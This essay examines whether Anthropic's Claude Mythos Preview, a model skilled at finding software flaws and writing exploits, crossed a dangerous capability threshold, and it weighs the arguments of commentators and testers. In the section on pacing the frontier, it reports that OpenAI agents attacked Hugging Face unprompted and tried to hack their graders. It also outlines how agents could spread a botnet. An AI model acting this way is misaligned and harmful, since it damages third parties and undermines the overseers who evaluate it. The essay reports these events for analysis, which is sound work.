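# When a jump in AI capability marks a dangerous threshold

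## What a dangerous threshold is, and the model that raised the question

In AI safety, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could enable or cause serious harm unless new safeguards are in place. Developers and government testers watch for such thresholds in cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. Scores on tests of these abilities have risen quickly, so a record score alone is little evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Someone still has to judge whether the model has become capable enough to put people at risk of serious harm. People began arguing publicly about that judgement in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a new model and declined to offer it to the general public.

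### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to process video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

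Security researchers distinguish a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use, from an exploit, which is working code that uses it. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's team searched for vulnerabilities. The team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to hold bugs, and a final copy screened out reports that were true but trivial.

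Mythos Preview differed most from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, in its ability to write exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the experiment was rerun, though against a test version of Firefox without the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. The model had not been trained specifically for this work. The team attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that other developers' models would acquire it too.

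Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld their details. For some of them, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document that can later prove the company had the document when it published the hash. But hired security experts reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

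Anthropic withheld the model because the same skill serves both attack and defence. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more in the long run, once they could fix bugs before shipping code, but thought attackers might have the advantage in the short term if developers released such models carelessly. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic and eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) expanded on the motive for withholding the model in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, writing that they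 had worried most about its ability to assemble small exploits into end-to-end attacks.

Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs, and planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model. In October 2026 it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that gives qualifying security professionals tiered access to its most capable models.

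### Jump, level and action

Commentators reacted to the news very differently. Paulo Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the initiative a "consequential cybersecurity breakthrough". This is the breakthrough framing, which treats a new model mainly as an achievement. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign", using the warning framing, which treats a new model mainly as a sign of danger that calls for action. The developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quoted Friedman's column to dispute it, and saw "solid incremental progress".

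Much of this disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. Newport mainly cited the difference between two models on one test, which is evidence about the size of the gain. Friedman imagined a world in which every criminal could hack major infrastructure, and he took Anthropic's caution as evidence that such a world was close. Willison was judging the decision to restrict the model's release. Newport could be right about the size of the gain and Friedman could still be right to worry, and the restriction could be sensible even if both were wrong.

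It helps to ask three questions separately. The first is whether the gain was a capability jump, meaning it was larger than the recent trend predicts. Answering this requires a series of past scores and a line fitted to them. The second is whether the model has reached a level at which serious harm becomes feasible. That depends on what an attack requires, what the defences are like, and what people could already do without the model, not on the trend. The third is what the developer or a government should do about it. The downsides of acting and of waiting matter here, as does how likely each is to prove a mistake.

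A large jump in capability can matter less than a small one that starts from a higher level. Suppose that an attack on a company's network takes 32 steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the attack with probability p^32. A new model that raises p from 0.20 to 0.70 has made a huge jump by ordinary standards, but it still completes the attack only about once in 90,000 attempts. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 is a much smaller gain, but it increases the chance of a complete attack from 3% to 38%. Real attackers can retry a failed step and real steps differ in difficulty, so the exact figures mean little, but the same pattern holds for most long tasks in which one failure ruins the whole attempt.

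Something close to each case has happened. Newport recalled a 2024 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, exploited almost none. Yet the best models of that time could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested Mythos Preview independently on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing how far a model can carry an attack. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Six more steps is a moderate gain, but Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of its 10 attempts,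 which no earlier model had done.

Anthropic gave different answers on jump, level and action. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, called the model a larger jump in capabilities than most previous releases. On level, it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic withheld the model anyway, adding in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. That policy is Anthropic's safety framework, a published document in which a developer names capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires.

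The policy's scope helps explain this combination. The catastrophic risks that Anthropic weighed under it were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and AI systems that dramatically speed up research, but not cyberattacks. The policy also uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of hacks at hospitals and banks could be very serious and still fall far short of that. Whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold therefore depends partly on which harms the threshold covers and how severe they have to be.

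### How testers measure a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks, each of which gives the model a rough description of a past flaw in real open-source software and asks it to trigger that flaw. Anthropic reported scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6, the gap that Newport found unremarkable. The forum post *General capability* cautions that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. The baseline can also change. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later analysis by the research group Epoch AI, used an updated figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap to nine points.

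A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, is saturated. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of the puzzles ten times each, and it solved them every time, so the test cannot measure how much harder a puzzle the model could have solved. A benchmark can also saturate below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the software flaw too vaguely, and it suspects that the attainable maximum is lower than 95%. If so, some gains near the top of the scale look modest partly because there is little room left to improve.

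The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get round saturation. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Wherever the same models have taken several benchmarks, it can work out which of these are harder, and models that do well on the harder ones receive higher scores. In its simplest form the idea is a logistic curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

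where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s a number for how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The units are arbitrary: in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the group fixed the scale by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A rise of ten points need not mean the same amount of added ability everywhere on the scale, a weakness that *General capability* compares to that of IQ scores.

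Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which relies mostly on the company's internal benchmarks. Its values are not comparable with Epoch's. They are also least reliable for the most capable models, where they matter most. Few of the benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score has wide error bars.

The research non-profit METR took a different approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR times paid professionals on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures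 task difficulty, not how long the model works, and it does not mean GPT-5 can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, on tasks of roughly that length GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks at a stricter success rate of 80%. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Time horizons, too, can be measured reliably only up to a limit. METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

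Cyber ranges are harder to saturate, and they look more like real attacks because the model has to string many steps together. But they are easier than most real targets. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for actions that would have set off security alerts. From the result on "The Last Ones", AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

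All of these measures depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. Testers count the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For its time horizons, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. On the cyber ranges it allows 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Results also depend on the model version. The first Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". Weeks later, a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and doubled the model's success rate on "The Last Ones" to 6 in 10. A failed test is therefore weak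 evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might succeed with a larger budget or after an update.

### Three positions and what divides them

Some see the jump as a warning and argue that a sudden gain in an ability useful to attackers justifies acting before any harm appears, because proof may come only with the damage. Others see ordinary progress. They argue that Mythos Preview continued a years-long rise, and that its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, is much smaller than the headlines implied. A third group argues that a developer or regulator should act when a model crosses a threshold written down before anyone saw the scores, regardless of the size of the jump or the reaction to it.

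People disagree partly about measurement. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, meaning that steady progress would have reached its score seven months later, but the estimate has a wide margin of error and does not cover every skill. A smaller lead would strengthen the case that this is ordinary progress, but it would not affect the case for setting thresholds in advance, since a steady trend also crosses them. People also disagree about history, because a warning deserves more weight if technologies often leap and earlier alarms proved sound than if most of those alarms came to nothing. Another disagreement is over how much a simulated network with no defenders differs from a real one. Even people who agreed on all of this could disagree about what to do while the evidence is mixed, because they could still differ on whether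 a false alarm or a missed threshold is the worse mistake.

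## The case for reading a capability jump as a warning

Thomas Friedman interrupted his columns on the war with Iran to write *Anthropic’s Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026), in which he called Claude Mythos Preview a stunning advance that had arrived sooner than expected. The newsletter NextDraft, in *Restraint Constraint*, highlighted his central fear, that bad actors with such a tool "could hack pretty much every major software system in the world". According to Al Jazeera's Arabic report on the column, Friedman compared the moment to the discovery of the nuclear bomb. He wanted governments to work on non-proliferation and to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. He also cited his friend Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, who expected small groups and even individuals to gain hacking abilities that only powerful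 states once had. Mundie proposed strictly controlling the release of such models, giving responsible organisations time to secure their systems, and building protected digital environments for essential services.

Four arguments support reading a capability jump as a warning. They rest on different premises, so refuting one does not refute the others.

### A model on trend can still be dangerous

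A model is dangerous if people can use it to do serious harm, whether or not forecasters predicted its score. If Mythos Preview was as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed, people could do serious harm with it, so it needed new precautions even if its score was exactly on the trend line.

In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview "continues a long-term trend", but it also urged defenders to prepare for attacks that could become more frequent and less predictable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Claude Mythos #3*. He did not think Mythos Preview, which is larger than Anthropic's earlier models, broke the trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed. But he counted the new ability to train useful models of that size as a break in itself, and he thought the model had crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills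 became "quite scary".

Steady progress in an underlying ability can suddenly change what a model can do in practice. The writer Scott Alexander, who thought that AI hacking had improved mostly continuously, gave the example of an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a benchmark containing only tasks that require an IQ of 120, it would score 0% for 19 years and then 100% in the twentieth. Alexander was warning that a badly chosen benchmark can make smooth progress look like a leap. Mowshowitz agreed, but replied that sometimes the tasks that matter are the ones that require a minimum level of ability, and then the practical effect is sudden.

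One of Anthropic's internal tests showed such a jump. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, in which an attacker takes over what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. In under a day, and for less than $2,000, Mythos Preview also turned publicly known flaws in Linux into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Skilled researchers have typically needed days or weeks to do this for a single flaw.

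Opponents usually deny that this level of skill is enough to cause serious harm, or that Mythos Preview added much to what people could already do. A cybersecurity group isolated the relevant code for some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models, which recovered much of the same analysis. Defenders of the warning replied that the group had already done the hardest part by picking out the right code. The group answered that small models are cheap enough to run on everything, so nobody needs to know where to look. That is a fair point about finding flaws, but it is much weaker for writing exploits, which had worried Anthropic most and where the group accepted that Mythos Preview was probably unmatched. After AISI published its results, Mowshowitz modestly lowered his estimate of the danger, because he read them as a sign that the model would struggle against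 strong defences.

### Other developers will catch up within months

If Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic believed, other developers will acquire it too, and some of them may release it without safeguards. Organisations need longer to repair their software than other developers need to catch up. Withholding one model can therefore only delay the danger, so people who make this argument address their warning to the whole industry.

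How much time it gains depends on how soon rivals build similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI would need a matter of months and Google a few more. He guessed that open models, which anyone can download and run, would take one to two years, and expected bugs to be much harder to find by then. His estimate for open models matters most for misuse, because a developer cannot block a dangerous request to a model that runs on someone else's computer.

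Defenders were finding flaws much faster than they could fix them. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. The company added about 150 organisations to the initial 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need access to the best cyber tools.

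On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release of such abilities. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had changed its position. A sceptic could take the release as a sign that Anthropic had overstated the danger in April, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's original plan for a temporary restriction. Either way, defenders had about two months before the public could use a model of this class.

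The premise easiest to dispute here is that attackers will gain more than defenders when the skill spreads. Carlini and colleagues themselves cited a precedent against it. When security researchers first used fuzzers, tools that feed a program many random inputs until it crashes, people worried that fuzzers would help attackers find more flaws. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence. A model by Jacob Gloudemans, which Mowshowitz discussed, gives another reason for optimism. If everyone finds and patches flaws quickly, attackers can no longer stockpile exploits for later use, and most have no particular target they want to hit today.

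Mowshowitz doubted the model's assumptions that the supply of exploits is limited and that defenders protect the systems that matter. He also pointed out that an intelligence agency that has kept an exploit in reserve for years might use it before it stops working. Anthropic shared the optimists' view of the long run but worried about the transition, and nobody knows how long that will last.

### The next jump may arrive before the defences

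In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced a model that wrote exploits routinely. Mowshowitz, who had expected something like this soon, thought the timing had surprised even its developers. Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to think progress would stop there. If a dangerous ability can appear unplanned and within months, while defences take years to build, people have to prepare for the next such ability before they know what it will be.

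Some who hold this view think critics of the Mythos announcement were wrong to judge it on hacking alone. They think it mattered more that models were still improving quickly as developers scaled them up, and that each large gain can bring a risk nobody planned for, as it did this time with hacking. Anthropic made a similar prediction in June, writing that this would "not be the last time" it faced such a challenge. Those who make this argument also concede that Anthropic invited some of the doubt, because it announced the model on a polished website, compared it mainly with its own earlier models, and had an obvious commercial interest in the result.

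In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a more general precaution in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the software that was grading them.

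The incident did little economic damage and hurt no one. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents behaving the same way could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gain in capability can be dangerous even if a model's behaviour gets no worse, because the same fault does more damage in a more capable model.

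Amodei wanted to slow development, not halt it. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted developers to use the time to work on operational discipline, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

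An opponent can deny that one surprise makes another likely, and Mowshowitz's own explanation of the jump supports this objection. If Anthropic gained mainly by learning to train a larger model, the next jump of this kind may not come until models get larger again. The argument for treating the jump as a warning is also in some tension with the claim that Mythos Preview was on trend, because a predictable rise gives defenders time to plan. The two are consistent only if a model's scores are easier to forecast than what it can do in practice. Mowshowitz believed they were. He found the general direction predictable but thought the practical consequences were not obvious before people saw the model at work. Amodei's version of the argument also depends on the disputed claim that AI is speeding up AI research.

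Some people who accept the warning think Amodei's response is too weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace of development. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believed that developers could build AI safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei had not defended this belief or explained how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound every developer, since that would remove the worry about authoritarian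 states.

### No agreed signal will ever come

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against waiting for clearer evidence. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and it begins with a psychology experiment.

In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10% of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke. Each student tried to look calm to avoid seeming panicky, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem even though, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it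 is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when it sounds because everyone learns at the same time that leaving is acceptable.

Yudkowsky thought the signs of approaching AGI would always be ambiguous. He argued that people will not act together on an ambiguous danger until some signal makes it common knowledge that action is reasonable, that nothing short of AGI itself will be such a signal, and that by the time AGI exists, it will be too late for most useful preparation. If so, people who wait for an agreed signal will wait too long, and those who see a danger should start work while others still disagree.

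Yudkowsky supported the second premise partly with history. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong, outsiders are unlikely to see it coming. Yudkowsky also argued that people can always explain an achievement away afterwards. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, most people concluded that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI systems have since passed several milestones that people once proposed as alarms, including the Turing test, and few people took any of them to mean that AGI was imminent.

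The historical cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that did arrive, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The cases show that an expert's sense that an invention is far off tells us little about when it will arrive, but they don't show that AGI is near. Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines being able to do every occupation in 121 years, but every task in only 44. To him, this meant that the researchers had no real model of progress. A commenter on the essay suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the researchers asked about occupations had just estimated when several individual jobs would be automated and felt obliged to put the last one much later.

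Most opponents would say that some signal can work. Another commenter observed that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so institutions could choose a milestone, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train themselves to act on it. This is similar to the argument for setting thresholds in advance. Mythos Preview is also a partial counterexample to the claim that no signal can work, since Anthropic and dozens of other organisations, some of them direct competitors, acted together within weeks on evidence that outsiders could barely check. But hacking may be an unusually easy case, because anyone can verify that an exploit works and there is no comparable test for how close AGI is.

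Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument cannot show that any particular jump is dangerous. It would have applied equally in 1997, when acting on Deep Blue would have been a mistake. It removes one reason for waiting, but the case for acting on Mythos Preview has to come from the other arguments. People who take warnings seriously also disagree about when waiting stopped making sense. Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that researchers could already do useful safety work. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense even in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

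Reactions to Amodei's September essay partly support Yudkowsky's view. As Alberto Romero recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some other readers thought it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, and some thought pacing was nowhere near enough. Amodei had expected some of this and admitted in the essay that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss.

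## The case that the jump is ordinary progress

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had built a model somewhat better than its last one and presented it as a leap. Others hold that, whatever the size of the gain, the harm a model does depends mostly on the defences, institutions and people around it. A large gain in hacking ability could lead to little damage if most systems were well defended, and a small gain could lead to a lot if most were not.

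### The size of the gain

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised AI companies' claims about language models for years. In his first response to the announcement, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (April 2026), he guessed that the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic claimed. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who asked under what conditions the model had found security flaws and how much people had helped it. Marcus soon argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with a key protection switched off, that freely available models could do part of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

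An attacker who passed Anthropic's Firefox test would still have to break out of the browser's protective sandbox to reach the rest of the computer, so Marcus called the result a proof of concept and not an immediate threat. Other critics noted that although Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of its attempts, it nearly always used the same two bugs, which developers had already fixed in later versions of Firefox. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

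The 72% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model could break into a browser without such convenient bugs. It is still evidence of a large gain, because Opus 4.6 succeeded only about 1% of the time against the same version of Firefox. The criticism also doesn't apply to the exploit that Mythos Preview built from known Linux flaws.

Marcus conceded that the freely available models had worked on a simplified version of the task and that Mythos Preview was more sophisticated. He based his claim that it was only incrementally better on its general scores. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May, he cited a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which the model was not far off the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the index combines many kinds of benchmark, so a model can be near the trend overall and still be well ahead at writing exploits.

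Newport argued that the ability was not new either. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported that its security team had used the model to find more than 500 previously unknown exploitable flaws, some decades old. Newport pointed out that Anthropic made almost the same claim when it announced Mythos, with "thousands" in place of 500. He judged the size of the improvement by CyberGym, on which Anthropic's score had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%.

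That rise means Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6. On a logistic curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same improvement would take a model from 50% to 71%, but only from 90% to 96%, because scores flatten near the top. Epoch AI later put Opus 4.6 at 74%, which would make the equivalent rise 50% to 63%. "Solid incremental progress" reasonably describes either rise. The weakness of Newport's argument is his choice of test. CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger a flaw that someone has already described, and Mythos Preview had improved far more at turning flaws into working exploits.

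Newport also suspected that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. He proposed that readers almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. AISI's tests partly met that standard. The Indian Express reported in *Mythos shock* (2026) that AISI found the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, far more than earlier models. Newport had also presented tests of small models by the head of Hugging Face and by the security researcher Stanislav Fort as separate findings, but a reader pointed out that they were the same experiment.

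### Company claims and test scores

Some critics go further than Newport and treat the documents that accompany a new model as advertising. A developer spends billions of dollars on a model and hopes to attract billions more, so it has good reason to make the model look impressive. These critics raised the possibility that Mythos Preview wasn't ready for release, and that Anthropic was using the delay to build excitement before its stock-market listing.

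Others replied that a company selling to businesses does not normally advertise by calling its product dangerous, or by publishing long documents that admit mistakes outsiders would struggle to find. Neither side can prove what Anthropic's motives were, but AISI's results are evidence about the model either way.

The same critics distrust benchmark scores. Few benchmark designers have checked whether a high score predicts success at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Solutions leak into later models' training text, and researchers have found ways to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task. Anthropic checked a few of Mythos Preview's benchmarks and concluded that memorisation could not explain most of the improvement. Yet the model did significantly worse on the 20% of questions it was least likely to have memorised, even on a benchmark whose designers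 had tried to prevent memorisation.

Those questions may also have been harder, so the drop does not prove that the model had memorised the rest. And a model can't memorise the location of a flaw nobody has found, so memorisation is a better objection to claims about Mythos Preview's general ability than to claims about its hacking.

### A success rate of 50%

In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its graph of time horizons, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph, because METR had too few tasks hard enough to measure it. Marcus replied that METR had run out of tasks only at the arbitrary standard of 50% success. If METR required success 80% or 95% of the time, the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement. He considered reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a 50% horizon does not measure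 reliable performance.

Marcus also complained that the graph covers only software tasks that take a day or two at most, whereas a real engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. He thought that much of the recent progress came from tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. He expected these tools to help most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was an important step towards general superintelligence.

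The reliability objection is sound for many jobs. A commenter on Marcus's essay observed that an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to someone who reviews each result and keeps the good ones, but a disaster for a company that sends the results straight to customers. Attackers are often more like the reviewer, because they can see whether an exploit works. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97%. This reasoning applies best when attackers can test exploits on their own copy of the software, since failed attempts on a live system may alert its defenders.

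A stricter standard may also only delay the trend. Marcus acknowledged that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% one. If a model's 80% horizon is always a fifth of its 50% horizon, and both double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or a little over nine months, after the 50% horizon does. As Marcus pointed out, there are no comparable data at 95% or 99%, and the delay there could be much longer.

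Marcus also objected to extending the curve indefinitely. He compared it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling at that rate until adulthood. AI progress could slow because energy or chips run short, or because current methods work poorly on less formal problems. He guessed that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs.

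If the sceptics are right about the size of the gain, people had no reason to think that AI development had suddenly entered a new phase, but Mythos Preview could still have been dangerous. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so a model on trend can do things that few people had prepared for a year earlier. Newport's own examples suggest a steep trend. Anthropic reported finding hundreds of previously unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 and thousands with Mythos Preview about two months later, although the counts depend partly on how hard its team looked. Marcus argued that growth must stop eventually, but it may not stop before models become dangerous.

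In his first reaction, Marcus wrote that an AI system does not have to be AGI to cause harm, and that Mythos Preview might wreak havoc even if it was unreliable outside coding and mathematics. He praised Anthropic's restraint but doubted that all its competitors would show the same, and he wanted government oversight of releases and an international treaty. Even when he called the announcement overblown, he took it as proof that regulators and engineers had work to do. His view had changed little by May, when he wrote that there was "no need (yet?) to panic".

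### Why a capable model need not do much harm

A year before Mythos Preview, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing but deny that this will transform society suddenly.

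They argue that a better model takes effect slowly, because someone has to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. The risk of serious errors slows progress further. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe.

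Benchmarks don't measure these later steps. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam overemphasizes knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, and underemphasizes a lawyer's practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the tasks easiest to measure are the least likely to resemble complex professional work, and that AI researchers therefore consistently overestimate the practical effects of their progress.

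Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to capability thresholds in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People determine a system's power by deciding what it may access and whether it may act without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that humans must lose control once AI reaches some level of capability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could not doubt that they had succeeded and whose use changed world politics almost immediately.

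Hacking is a difficult case for this distinction because hackers gain access that nobody granted them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained power this way. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the systems that an AI might attack. They expect better cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure to protect people from both criminals and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

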